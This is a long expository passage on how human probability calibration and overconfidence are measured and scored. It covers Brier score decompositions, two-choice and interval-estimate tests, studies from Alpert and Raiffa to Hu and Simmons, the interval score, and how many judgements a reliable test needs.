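A low calibration index can also make someone's confidence judgements look better than they are. Someone who says 70% to all 200 questions and gets 140 right has an index of zero, although her confidence doesn't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. The index doesn't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident, because squaring the differences removes their sign. Being 5 points underconfident at 50% adds as much to the index per answer as being 5 points overconfident at 70%.

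A forecaster can have high resolution even if he gives higher probabilities to events that don't happen than to events that do. Yates describes a market analyst who gives only two forecasts. Prices rise every time he says there is a 20% chance of a rise, and never when he says 70%. His resolution is perfect despite his very poor calibration, and an investor could profit by buying whenever he said 20% and selling whenever he said 70%. Yates concludes that discrimination is the more fundamental skill, because calibration concerns only whether a forecaster attaches the right numbers to the distinctions he makes. He also thinks psychologists had paid too much attention to calibration.

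That is convincing for an investor who has the analyst's record and can use it to correct the analyst's stated confidence. A patient whose surgeon gives an operation a 90% chance of success usually has only the number. If the operations she rates at 90% succeed 75% of the time, the patient will be too optimistic, even if the surgeon is good at judging which operations are more likely to succeed.

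The calibration index and the resolution also depend on how the tester groups the answers. Suppose he combines Ruth's 50% answers with her 70% answers, and her 90% answers with her 100% answers. The first group has 100 answers with a mean confidence of 62%, of which 61 are correct, and the second has 100 with a mean confidence of 94%, of which 79 are correct. The curve now has two points, the lower one almost on the diagonal, and no longer shows the underconfidence at 50%. The calibration index falls to 0.0113 and the resolution to 0.0081. Murphy's formula now gives 0.2132 instead of 0.212, because it is exact only if all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence. Putting all the answers in one group would reduce the calibration index to 0.0064, the square of her over/underconfidence score, and the resolution to zero.

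Very fine groups distort the scores more, even though the person's judgement is the same. If Ruth had written a slightly different number for every answer (70.1%, 70.2% and so on), each group would contain a single answer and its proportion correct would be either 0 or 1. Her resolution would be 0.21, apparently perfect, and her calibration index would be about 0.21, nearly twice the worst that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had seen.

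Lichtenstein and Fischhoff handled this by always using six groups: 50–59%, 60–69%, 70–79%, 80–89%, 90–99% and exactly 100%. A tester should fix such groups in advance and plot each point at the group's mean confidence, not at the middle of its range. If most people in the 90–99% group said 90%, plotting them at 95% would exaggerate their overconfidence by up to 5 points. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, object more generally to estimating calibration from proportions in pooled answers, and fit a statistical model instead.

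### Yates's covariance decomposition

Yates found a way to split the Brier score without grouping the answers at all. It begins with two averages. Ruth's mean confidence was 80.6% when she was right and 72% when she was wrong, a difference of 0.086. Multiplying the unrounded difference by *C*(1 − *C*), which is 0.21, gives the covariance between her confidence and her accuracy, 0.018. The variance of her stated probabilities is 0.0316. The formula is:

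Brier score = *C*(1 − *C*) + (mean confidence − *C*)² + variance of confidence − 2 × covariance

For Ruth, this gives 0.21 + 0.0064 + 0.0316 − 0.036 = 0.212.

The second term is the square of the over/underconfidence score, so the formula shows how much general overconfidence adds to the total. In Ruth's case, it adds very little. Unlike resolution, the covariance can be negative, as it would be for the backwards analyst.

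Yates also divides the variance of Ruth's confidence into two parts. If she had said 80.6% every time she was right and 72% every time she was wrong, her averages would have been the same and the variance would have been only 0.0015. The other 0.0301, about 95% of the total, is scatter, the variation in her confidence that had nothing to do with whether she was right. Some scatter is unavoidable, because nobody can give all their wrong answers the same confidence without knowing which they are, but it does show how weakly Ruth's confidence was related to whether her answers were correct.

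A comparison of Chinese and American participants shows why the extra detail can be useful. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) reports a study that gave the same 29 questions to 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, and 44 students at the University of Michigan. The groups had almost the same Brier score, 0.226 in Beijing and 0.220 in Michigan. The Beijing group was more overconfident (a median of +0.134 against +0.072) and had more scatter (0.032 against 0.025), but the median difference between their confidence in right and in wrong answers was also larger (0.117 against 0.089). The Beijing participants were better at telling which of their answers were right, but worse at putting numbers on their confidence. The Brier score alone would not have shown these differences, and a researcher who looked only at calibration would have judged the Beijing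 group worse.

### When people can say less than 50%

To calculate the proportion correct on a full-range test, Lichtenstein and colleagues count an answer above 50% as correct if the statement is true and an answer below 50% as correct if it is false. They count half of the answers at exactly 50% as correct, since the person has not chosen a side. Ruth got 22 of her 40 guesses right on the half-range test, but only 20 would count as correct under this rule, which would lower her proportion correct to 0.69 and raise her score from +0.08 to +0.09.

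The choice of format has a much larger effect on resolution. Suppose the tester had presented Ruth's 200 questions as statements, half naming the answer she favours and half the answer she rejects, and her beliefs were the same. Her 40 answers of 100% on the half-range test would become 100% for 20 statements, of which 17 are true, and 0% for 20 others, of which 3 are true. If her other answers divide in the same way, the terms are as follows.

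| Format | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-range | 0.0125 | 0.0105 | 0.21 | 0.212 |
| Full-range | 0.0120 | 0.0500 | 0.25 | 0.212 |

The Brier score is unchanged, because giving 10% to a false statement receives the same penalty as giving 90% to a true one. But resolution is almost five times as high. On the half-range test, resolution measured how well Ruth could tell her right answers from her wrong ones, whereas on the full-range test it measures how well she can tell true statements from false ones. That is easier because it includes everything she knew when she chose her answers. So a resolution of 0.05 on a full-range test does not show better self-knowledge than 0.01 on a half-range test.

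Probabilities on the full-range scale can be too extreme at both ends, which corresponds to overconfidence on the half-range scale. They can also be too high throughout, which is a bias towards saying "true" or "rain". Subtracting the proportion of true statements from the mean stated probability measures only this bias.

In Yates's basketball study, 38 students and staff at two Michigan universities predicted the winners of 20 college games and gave their confidence from 50% to 100%. Yates converted each answer into a probability that the home team would win. Home teams won 13 of the 20 games, and the participants' mean probability was 0.138 below the proportion of home wins. This difference shows that they underestimated the home teams' chances, but someone who treated it as an over/underconfidence score would mistake it for underconfidence. Only nine of the 38 had a better Brier score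 than they would have got by giving the home team a 65% chance in every game, and 15 did worse than if they had said 50% throughout.

The recalculation of Ruth's answers assumed that the format didn't affect what she believes or reports. In *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, Ronis and Yates (1987) tested three ways of asking for probabilities about basketball games and general-knowledge questions. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, they found that overconfidence depended partly on the method. Researchers therefore can't assume that converting full-range answers gives the score the same people would have got on a half-range test.

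People are not always overconfident on full-range tests either. In a 1975 study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked 150 Israeli students to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as his meeting Mao at least once. The curve for their 1,921 answers stayed close to the diagonal except at 0%, 70% and 100%. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain why these students did so well, as they were neither foreign-policy experts nor practised at giving probabilities.

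### How often are people wrong when they are certain?

The top of the confidence scale matters most for many practical purposes, because people who are certain do not look for more evidence or prepare for being wrong. Ruth was wrong on six (15%) of the 40 answers she was certain of.

In 1977 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein published *Knowing with Certainty*, which reported experiments on people's confidence in their answers. Across several question formats, people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. To test whether people did not know how to use a probability scale, the researchers asked another group which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and what the odds were that their answer was right. When participants gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, whereas a well-calibrated person would be right about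 99% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were wrong on at least one answer in ten. A twenty-minute lecture on odds and probability did not remove the error, and most participants in follow-up experiments were willing to bet money on their near-certain answers.

Later results are similar. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1981 study, men were right on 84% of the answers they gave with 100% confidence, and women on 81%. The Beijing participants reported 100% confidence in nearly half of their answers, and about 83% of those were right.

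Part of this error probably comes from the choice of questions, since the students in Konstanz were wrong much less often when they were certain about randomly drawn city pairs than when they were certain about general knowledge. Two more studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe show that what people are judging matters too. In one, 20 students gave probabilities for each of the four options in a classroom exam on material they had studied. Most of the time they gave one option a probability of 1, and they were right in 98.7% of those cases. In the other, people predicted which of five ranges a stock's price movement would fall into. They gave one range a probability of 1 in only 40 of 7,896 forecasts, and 28 of those 40 were wrong.

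The Brier score is a poor tool for studying near-certainty, because it barely distinguishes between very high probabilities. Someone who is right 85% of the time scores 0.147 if she always gives odds of 100 to 1, and 0.150 if she always gives odds of a million to one, although the second claim is far more extravagant. The logarithmic score, which averages the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to the correct answer, separates these cases sharply. But as Yates points out, one wrong answer at 100% makes the average infinitely bad, whatever the person said about everything else. Ruth and almost everyone else who has taken these tests would have the worst possible score. It is simpler to report how many answers were given as certain and what proportion of them were correct.

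### A large modern sample

Most of the classic curves came from a few dozen people and a few hundred questions at most. *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions* (Martín-Luengo, Zinchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports far more data, with over 50,000 answers from 103 Russian speakers, mostly students and recent graduates, to 500 four-option questions. Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and each point on the resulting curve is based on more than 200 answers.

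Women got 61% of the questions right and had a mean confidence of 64%. Men got 60% right and had a mean confidence of 68%. Their over/underconfidence scores were about +0.03 and +0.08, but their calibration indices were nearly identical (0.041 and 0.040). Both indices indicate a typical gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. This is much larger than either group's average overconfidence, so most of the miscalibration must have come from errors that cancelled out in the average. Martín-Luengo and colleagues describe the calibration curve as showing the hard-easy effect, but the curve sorts answers by confidence rather than difficulty, and response error can flatten it in the same way.

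The scale may have caused some of these errors. Someone who guesses among four options will be right 25% of the time, so a guess deserves a confidence of 25%. The Russian scale labelled 0% "totally unsure", which invites people who are guessing to say 0% and so appear underconfident by 25 points. The researchers also took the questions from quiz and exam websites and chose them to cover every level of difficulty, so the average score does not show how overconfident Russians are about general knowledge as a whole.

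A second set of norms shows how much the confidence scale can affect the score. In *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* (Martín-Luengo, Zinchenko and colleagues, 2024), 145 people judged 500 statements and chose one of five verbal labels for their confidence. The researchers coded "completely sure" as 100%, "highly sure" as 80%, "moderately sure" as 50%, "not sure" as 30% and "totally unsure" as 0%. Mean confidence was 53% and about 66% of answers were correct, which gives a score of −0.13 and suggests strong underconfidence.

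But someone who is totally unsure whether a statement is true still has a 50% chance of being right. If we convert the same codes to the half-range scale, so that 0% becomes 50%, 50% becomes 75% and 100% stays at 100%, mean confidence rises to about 77% and the score becomes +0.10. The same answers now show the usual overconfidence. Neither version is right, because nobody asked the participants what probability they meant by "not sure". To measure overconfidence, a tester has to ask for probabilities, start the scale at the chance of guessing correctly, and tell people to give that number when they have no idea.

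## Scoring interval estimates

Two-choice questions show how well Ruth judges whether an answer is right. To find out how precisely she thinks she knows a quantity, the tester asks her for an interval. Suppose she gives 100 intervals and is 90% sure that each one contains the true value. If 50 of them do, her hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is 50%. Her overconfidence score is her stated confidence minus her hit rate, or 0.90 − 0.50 = +0.40.

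Some testers ask for several percentiles instead of one range. Ruth's 25th percentile for the number of countries in the United Nations is the number she thinks the true value has a 25% chance of falling below. Suppose she puts her 1st percentile at 120, her 25th at 150, her 75th at 180 and her 99th at 200. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe two indices for such answers. The interquartile index is the percentage of true values that fall between a person's 25th and 75th percentiles, and it should be 50. The surprise index is the percentage that fall outside the person's most extreme percentiles, and it should be 2 if those are the 1st and 99th. The UN has 193 members, so this answer lowers Ruth's interquartile index but does not count as a surprise.

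Testers should decide in advance how to count a true value that falls exactly on a bound. In one set of 55 temperature forecasts, 51% of the true values fell inside the interquartile range and another 16% fell on one of its bounds, so the index could be 51 or 67. Testers should also ask only about quantities whose true values they can look up. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Alpert-Raiffa Experiment*, a classroom questionnaire, asks for percentiles of the probability that a large earthquake will strike Los Angeles within 30 years. Nobody knows that probability, so testers would have to treat someone else's estimate as the truth.

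### Alpert and Raiffa's experiments

The questionnaire is named after the experiments that started this line of research. Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* circulated as a draft from 1969 and appeared in a book in 1982. The participants were students in Harvard Business School courses who already knew the basics of decision analysis. They gave five percentiles for each of ten quantities, including the proportion of student respondents who preferred bourbon to Scotch.

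In the first experiment, everyone gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, but Alpert and Raiffa described the two extreme values differently to each of four subgroups.

| Extreme values requested | Judgements | Surprises | Surprises if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 880 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 500 | 40% | 0.2% |
| Minimum and maximum possible | 700 | 47% | 0% |
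| "Astonishingly" low and high | 700 | 38% | not defined |

Nearly half of the true values fell outside the limits that students had given as the lowest and highest possible. The wording of the request made little difference. Students asked for limits that would miss one true value in 500 missed only slightly fewer than students asked for limits that would miss one in 50.

Alpert and Raiffa then ran three more groups. These students judged ten quantities and received a long report on how they had done, with the plea to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" ("fractile" is another word for percentile). Afterwards, they judged ten new quantities.

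| Group | Interquartile index before | After | Surprise index before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 2 and 3 | 33 | 44 | 39 | 23 |
| Group 4 | 36 | 43 | 21 | 9 |

Group 4, which included students from other departments, improved the most proportionally, but its members were still surprised more than four times as often as they should have been, and the students in groups 2 and 3 more than eleven times as often.

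The two indices also show that the students' extreme percentiles were worse calibrated than their quartiles. Assuming the errors in groups 2 and 3 were normally distributed around the students' medians, the interquartile ranges before feedback should have been about 1.6 times as wide, and the ranges from the 1st to the 99th percentile about 2.7 times as wide. After feedback these figures fell to about 1.2 and 1.9, so the interquartile ranges were close to wide enough, but the outer ranges were still far too narrow.

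The choice of questions affected the results, as it does in two-choice tests. On two questions about the preferences of the students themselves, 58% of the true values fell in the interquartile range and only 17% were surprises. Selvidge used questions of this kind in 1975 and found 56% and 10%. People seem to do much better on questions about a group they belong to than on questions about almanac facts.

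### Narrow intervals or poor guesses?

An interval can miss the true value because it is too narrow or because its midpoint is far from that value, and the hit rate does not show which. Suppose Ruth and Tom give 90% intervals for the heights of 100 buildings. Ruth's intervals are 20 metres wide, and her midpoints are off by 9 metres on average. Tom's are 100 metres wide, and his midpoints are off by 45 metres on average. If their errors follow a normal curve, both have a hit rate of about 62%, although Ruth knows far more about buildings.

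Ruth could raise her hit rate by widening her intervals or by learning more about buildings. If her average error fell from 9 metres to 5 and she kept the same widths, her hit rate would rise to about 89%. Pickhardt and Wallace saw a similar effect in 1974, when 32 graduate students played a production-planning game and predicted events one, two or three days ahead. The surprise index was 32% for predictions three days ahead and 7% for predictions one day ahead, when the students knew more about the event. It did not improve over the 17 days of the game, so practice did not make them better at allowing for what they did not know.

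*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) therefore compares the error that a person's intervals imply with the error she actually makes. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. Ruth's 20-metre intervals imply a standard deviation of 20/3.29 = 6.08 metres. The mean absolute error in a normal distribution is 0.798 times the standard deviation, which gives 4.85 metres. Her actual errors average 9 metres, so the ratio is 4.85/9 = 0.54. A ratio of 1 would mean that her intervals were the right width for her knowledge. At 0.54, they are about half as wide as they should be, and she would need intervals of about 37 metres.

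Tom's ratio is also 0.54, because his intervals fit his knowledge as badly as Ruth's fit hers. But the tester has to calculate the implied error and the actual error separately to get the ratio, and reporting both errors shows how much each person knows.

The ratio also has the advantage of being less sensitive to inconsistent widths. Suppose Tom's errors on another topic have a standard deviation of 10, so that his 90% intervals should be 33 units wide. His average width is right, but half of his intervals are 16.5 units wide and half are 49.5. The narrow ones contain 59% of the true values and the wide ones 99%, so his hit rate is 79%. Judged by hit rate, he looks overconfident by 11 points, because the narrow intervals lose more hits than the wide ones gain. The ratio, calculated from his average width, is 1. Soll and Klayman found that such inconsistency can produce apparent overconfidence,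 but that the main cause was intervals that were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

The result depends somewhat on the assumed curve. If Ruth thought that all heights within a certain range were equally likely and that heights outside it were impossible, her 20-metre intervals would imply a mean error of 5.56 metres and a ratio of 0.62. The tester has to calculate the ratio separately for each topic, since he cannot average errors in metres with errors in years. Within a topic, one enormous error can dominate the average.

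Neither number shows whether someone's guesses tend to be too high or too low. To find out, the tester needs to count the misses in each direction. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024) reports an experiment in which people's 90% intervals contained the true value only 30% to 35% of the time, and most of the misses were too high. The scale had a minimum but no maximum, which probably encouraged high guesses. Widening such intervals equally on both sides would help less than moving them down.

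People who rely on other people's ranges sometimes correct for narrowness by trial and error. A commenter on *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) describes how Ratings Central, which rates tournament players, asked tournament directors to imagine the best and worst new player they expected. It first divided that range by six to get a standard deviation, as though the range covered almost everyone. This did not work, so it divided by four instead, which made every standard deviation 50% larger and has worked well.

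### The gap between intervals and two-choice answers

People are much more overconfident when they give intervals than when they answer two-choice questions. In *Overconfidence*, Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) separated real bias from statistical effects that would appear anyway. They found little general overconfidence with two-choice questions but a great deal with intervals. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) also reported that overconfidence varied with how the question was asked, a pattern researchers call format dependence.

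Comparing the raw scores exaggerates the gap. Someone guessing blindly between two answers will be right half the time, but someone guessing the length of a river may never be right, so intervals leave more room for a high score. The gap is still large when answers with the same stated probability are compared, which is fairer. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experience, people are right about 75% of the time when they are 90% sure of a two-choice answer, whereas 90% intervals usually contain the true value between 30% and 60% of the time.

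In 1975, Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards tested both formats on the same 20 quantities. One group of students gave percentiles, and 34% of the true values were surprises. Another group gave probabilities for statements about fixed values, for example that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973, and the surprise index calculated from their answers was 5%. The groups had only seven to nine members each. The fixed values may also have helped the second group, because anyone who sees five values for Canada's population can guess roughly where the experimenters think the answer lies.

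Other studies avoid giving this hint by using ranges that participants produced. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes studies in which people asked for 90% intervals produced ranges that were much too narrow, but other people who saw those ranges said they were less than 90% sure of them. Because the ranges are the same, what people know about the quantity cannot fully explain the error, and producing a range must add to it.

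### Why people give narrow ranges

Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people find each bound by starting from their best guess and moving outwards, but stop too soon. They called this anchoring and adjustment. When they asked people for the 10th and 90th percentiles of various quantities, the true values fell beyond a given bound 24% of the time instead of 10%. Other people saw those bounds and gave the odds that the true value lay beyond them. Their odds were too cautious, perhaps because they started from even odds and also moved too little.

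In Selvidge's study, 8% of the true values were surprises when participants gave their quartiles and median before their extreme percentiles, compared with 16% when they gave the extremes first. If anchoring on the best guess kept the bounds too close together, people should have done worse when they thought about the middle of the range first. Anchoring may still affect some answers, but this result counts against it as the main cause of overly narrow intervals.

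Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed a different explanation in 2007, the naive sampling model. *Are All Data Created Equal?* summarises it as computing judgements from small samples of observations retrieved from memory. Under this model, Ruth answers a question about Thailand's population by recalling a few similar countries and assuming they represent all such countries.

Small samples lead to narrow ranges. Suppose Ruth recalls the populations of four random countries and gives the range from the smallest to the largest. On average, the range of *n* random values covers (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the distribution they come from, so hers covers 60%. To cover 90%, she would need to recall 19 countries. Now suppose the tester gives her a range and asks how likely it is to contain Thailand's population. If she answers with the share of her four countries that fall inside it, she will often be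 wrong, but not consistently too high or too low, because the share in a random sample equals the true share on average. She is therefore overconfident when she produces a range but not when she evaluates one, even though she relies on the same four countries.

This matches the format gap closely, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a more general model of judgement, explains the gap in the same way. *The samplr package*, software for simulating such models, produces interval estimates by stopping after a fixed number of samples. But memory cannot explain every narrow range. In 1973 Brown asked 31 people about 14 quantities and gave them extensive historical data for each. For the consumer price index in December 1970, for example, they had the figure for every quarter from March 1962 to June 1970. Even so, 42% of the true values were surprises. On 11 of the questions, people would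 have had no surprises if they had copied the lowest and highest figures they were given.

A third account holds that people do not try to give 90% intervals. Dorst and Mandelkern, in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, argue that people trade accuracy for informativeness. A guest asked when she will arrive for dinner says "5:30ish" because "between 5 and 8" would be more likely to be right but less useful. People asked for an interval have the same reason to compromise, since a narrower range rules out more answers. They have no such reason when asked for the probability that Britain has more than 60 million people, because 95% is no more informative an answer than 50%.

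In one study, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many were correct. Their average estimate was six, but people who were 90% sure of each interval should have said nine. Six out of ten is close to typical hit rates, so these people seem to have known roughly how often they would be right, but gave intervals they were less than 90% sure of.

One reader objected that people use rough ranges in daily life because nobody asks them for 90% ranges, and that it is still a mistake to give a rough range to a researcher who asks for a 90% range. Dorst called this a reasonable view and doubted that the two of them disagreed much. Another reader was not persuaded that such answers should be called rational. Dorst replied that in most studies it is not clear that participants gain anything by giving well-calibrated intervals. Pickhardt and Wallace offered some of their students course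 credit as a reward, and it made no difference to the number of surprises. That counts somewhat against the theory, though how much depends on whether the reward made honest intervals the best strategy.

### Do people respond to the percentage?

The dinner-guest theory also fits the finding that people's ranges often hardly depend on how sure they are supposed to be. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a study in which 99% intervals were not significantly wider than 75% intervals. For a normal distribution, the 99% interval is more than twice as wide. Alpert and Raiffa's first experiment, which used four versions of the extreme values, had already shown much the same thing.

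In *Do we measure overconfidence?*, Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016) tested whether people feel as confident in their intervals as the requested percentage implies. They varied that percentage and measured how confident people felt. The requested percentage had no effect on felt confidence, which differed greatly from person to person. Langnickel and Zeisberger propose comparing each person's hit rate with the confidence that person feels, instead of with the requested percentage. If Ruth's 90% intervals contain 50% of the true values and she expects them to contain 60%, her overconfidence score is +0.10 instead of the usual +0.40.

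If people give similar ranges whatever confidence level they are asked for, they should look overconfident at high levels and underconfident at low ones. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* reports that Budescu and Du found this pattern in 2007, with 90% intervals too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. So a test that uses only 90% intervals may measure how people respond to the number 90 as much as how well they know their own limits. A tester can check for this by asking different people for 50%, 70% and 90% intervals on the same questions.

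People adjust their ranges somewhat to the percentage requested, at least when one person has to give ranges for several percentages. In Alpert and Raiffa's groups 2 and 3, before feedback, the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile contained 61% of the true values and the interquartile range contained 33%. On a normal curve, these figures imply that the outer range was about twice as wide as the inner one, when it should have been about three and a half times as wide.

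### One range, two bounds or a histogram

Small changes in the request can widen people's intervals. A tester can ask for an 80% range, or ask first for a number that the true value has a 90% chance of exceeding and then for one that it has a 90% chance of falling below. The two requests are equivalent, but Dorst and Mandelkern report that in one study, single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time and separately requested bounds 57% of the time. Soll and Klayman attribute the difference to people searching their memory twice, once for each bound, and finding more varied evidence.

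People judge ranges better than they produce them, and Winman, Hansson and Juslin based a 2004 method on this. The tester fixes a target such as 90%, shows a participant a range, and asks how likely it is to contain the true value. If the answer is 70%, the next range is wider, and if it is 95%, the next range is narrower. They continue until the participant says 90%. The resulting intervals were less overconfident than those people produced directly, but according to Haran and colleagues, people went back to narrow ranges as soon as the format changed.

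Haran and colleagues proposed having people fill in a histogram. The tester divides the whole scale into bins, and the person gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. To get a 90% interval, the tester starts with the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins until the total reaches 90%, using only part of the last bin if necessary.

In their first experiment, 103 people from Pittsburgh predicted the city's high temperature a month ahead in three ways.

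| Method | Hit rate | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 74% | 23.6°F |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 74% | 33.2°F |
| 90% interval from a histogram | 88% | 31.8°F |

The first experiment gives only limited evidence that the histogram removes overconfidence, because all the true temperatures fell between 67°F and 73°F. The participants had in effect answered the same question, and a heatwave that month could have changed all three hit rates. In the second experiment, on temperatures in Washington, the hit rate was 29% for single ranges and 74% for histogram intervals, still well short of 90%. The width of the intervals also depended on the size of the bins. When the bins were 10°F wide, the intervals averaged about 33°F whether the scale covered 100 or 200 degrees, which suggests that bin size mattered more than the length of the scale.

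Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that histograms produce wide intervals because a person looking at nine empty bins may feel she ought to put something in each, even in bins she considers impossible. So in ten preregistered studies they measured every participant's confidence in the same way. In one study, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score and then filled in a histogram, gave a 90% interval or did neither. All of them then said how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the result.

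Across the studies, filling in a histogram usually raised people's confidence and sometimes made no difference. Hu and Simmons had expected it to lower confidence by making people think harder about being wrong. Distributing the probabilities seemed to convince people that they had been right all along. The researchers also failed to replicate Haran and colleagues' finding that people give wider ranges after practising with histograms.

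These results are compatible, because a histogram can yield a wider interval without making people less sure of their best guess. An engineer who needs a range for a cost estimate can reasonably use a histogram if she remembers that the choice of bins affects the width. A psychologist should not take the wider interval as evidence that the person has become less overconfident. Hu and Simmons doubt that intervals in any format are a good measure of confidence, partly because the width of people's intervals was almost unrelated to their willingness to bet on their predictions.

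### When the tester knows the true distribution

A hit rate depends partly on luck, since a true value may fall just inside or just outside a range. In a quiz of ten intervals, luck can easily decide the result. To reduce its role, Glaser, Langer and Weber (2013), in *True overconfidence in interval estimates*, proposed calculating the probability that an interval contains the outcome, rather than checking whether one outcome falls inside it.

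Suppose a computer draws a chart in which the next value is normally distributed around the last one with a standard deviation of 10. A 90% interval should extend 16.4 units on each side of the last value. If Ruth's interval extends only 10 units on each side, it has a 68% chance of containing the next value, and her score is 0.90 − 0.68 = +0.22, whatever that value turns out to be. Glaser and colleagues used artificial charts as well as real financial data and knowledge questions. Nobody can have special knowledge of an artificial chart, so differences in knowledge could not account for the overconfidence they found. The method is less reliable for real share prices, because the tester has to estimate the true distribution.

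Knowing the distribution also lets researchers examine which part of their uncertainty people neglect. Soll and colleagues asked people for histograms of everyday quantities, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Commuting times vary from worker to worker (aleatory uncertainty), and most people do not know exactly how they vary (epistemic uncertainty). Someone who allowed for both would give a wider distribution than the real spread of commuting times, because she might have put the middle in the wrong place.

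Soll and colleagues borrowed the Gini coefficient from economics to measure how widely people spread their probabilities. They rank a person's *N* bins from most to least likely, plot the running total of probability from 0 to 1 and find the area *J* under the line. The coefficient is *N*/(*N* − 1) × (2*J* − 1), which is 0 if all the bins have equal probability and 1 if one bin has all the probability. In their worked example, an imaginary judge estimates finishing times in the 2016 Boston Marathon using five bins. The area under his line is 0.658, so his coefficient is 1.25 × 0.316 = 0.395. The coefficient for the real finishing times is 0.689.

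The judge has spread his probabilities more widely than the runners' times were spread, but he is still overconfident. He gives a probability of 38% to his favourite bin, five to six hours, whereas fewer than a third of the runners finished in that hour. Most runners (57.6%) took between three and four hours.

In three experiments, people's distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones. That would be right for someone who knew the real distribution, but these people were overconfident because they had not widened their answers to allow for what they did not know. They were aware of their ignorance but did not know how to express it in the histogram. If this is right, Alpert and Raiffa's appeal to their students to "Admit what you don't know!" may not have addressed the problem. The students may have been willing to admit it without realising how much wider their ranges needed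 to be.

An economics experiment fits this account. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) asked people for 50% intervals. Their intervals contained the answer 46.6% of the time on politically charged questions and 42.0% of the time on a question about their own performance. When they predicted a random number between 0 and 100, their intervals contained it 54.6% of the time. Everyone knew the distribution in that case, so there was nothing to be ignorant of, and people made their intervals slightly too wide.

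### Rewarding honest intervals

It is hard to pay people for good intervals. If the tester pays for hits, Ruth should say that the Nile is between 1 and 100,000 kilometres long. If he pays her for having a hit rate of exactly 90%, she can give nine enormous ranges and one absurd one. Dorst and Mandelkern describe this trick and knew of no study that had solved the problem. Statisticians do have a rule that removes the incentive to cheat, usually called the interval score or Winkler score:

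Interval score = width of the interval + (2/*α*) × distance by which the true value falls outside it

Here *α* is the chance of a miss that the person is supposed to allow. For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.10 and the multiplier is 20. Lower scores are better. If Ruth gives a range 20 metres wide and the building is 3 metres taller than her upper bound, she scores 20 + 20 × 3 = 80. If the building's height falls inside the range, she scores 20.

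Ruth can expect the best score if she reports her interval honestly. Suppose she considers raising her upper bound by one metre. This adds 1 to her score for certain, but removes a penalty of about 20 if the true height is above the bound. Raising the bound is worthwhile as long as she thinks there is more than a 1 in 20 chance of that. She should therefore stop at her 95th percentile, and by the same reasoning her lower bound should be her 5th.

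With errors averaging 9 metres, Ruth would score about 66 on average with her 20-metre intervals and about 47 with 37-metre intervals. But the score also depends on knowledge, as the Brier score does in two-choice tests. If Tom's errors are five times as large as Ruth's, his average score will be five times as large even if both set the best possible widths. The tester should use the interval score to pay people or to compare forecasts of the same quantities. To show whether someone is overconfident, the tester should report the hit rate and the ratio of implied to actual error.

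Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, asked for a single estimate instead of an interval and penalised errors in one direction more than errors in the other. If Ruth's penalty per metre is nine times as large for guessing too high as for guessing too low, her best answer is her 10th percentile, so the less she thinks she knows, the further she should lower her estimate. People adjusted their estimates less than they should have, given how accurate they were. Since nobody had asked them for a range, neither a wish to give an informative one nor a misunderstanding of "90%" can explain their overconfidence.

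## How many judgements a test needs

A popular quiz asks people for ten 90% intervals and tells anyone with fewer than nine hits that they are overconfident. Suppose Ruth takes it. If she is perfectly calibrated and the ten questions are unrelated, the chance that she gets exactly *k* hits is:

10! / (*k*! (10 − *k*)!) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ

A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent judgements at 90% confidence gets ten hits 34.9% of the time, nine hits 38.7% and eight hits 19.4%. They get eight or fewer hits 26% of the time, seven or fewer 7.0%, and six or fewer 1.3%.

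To label no more than 5% of calibrated people overconfident, a tester can apply the label only to those who get six or fewer hits. Most moderately overconfident people will then pass, because someone whose true hit rate is 70% gets six or fewer only 35% of the time. The quiz is better at catching severe overconfidence. Someone whose true hit rate is 50%, which is common for 90% intervals, gets six or fewer 83% of the time.

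Passing a test of ten judgements is only weak evidence of good calibration. If Ruth gets nine hits out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her true hit rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If she gets seven, it runs from 35% to 93%.

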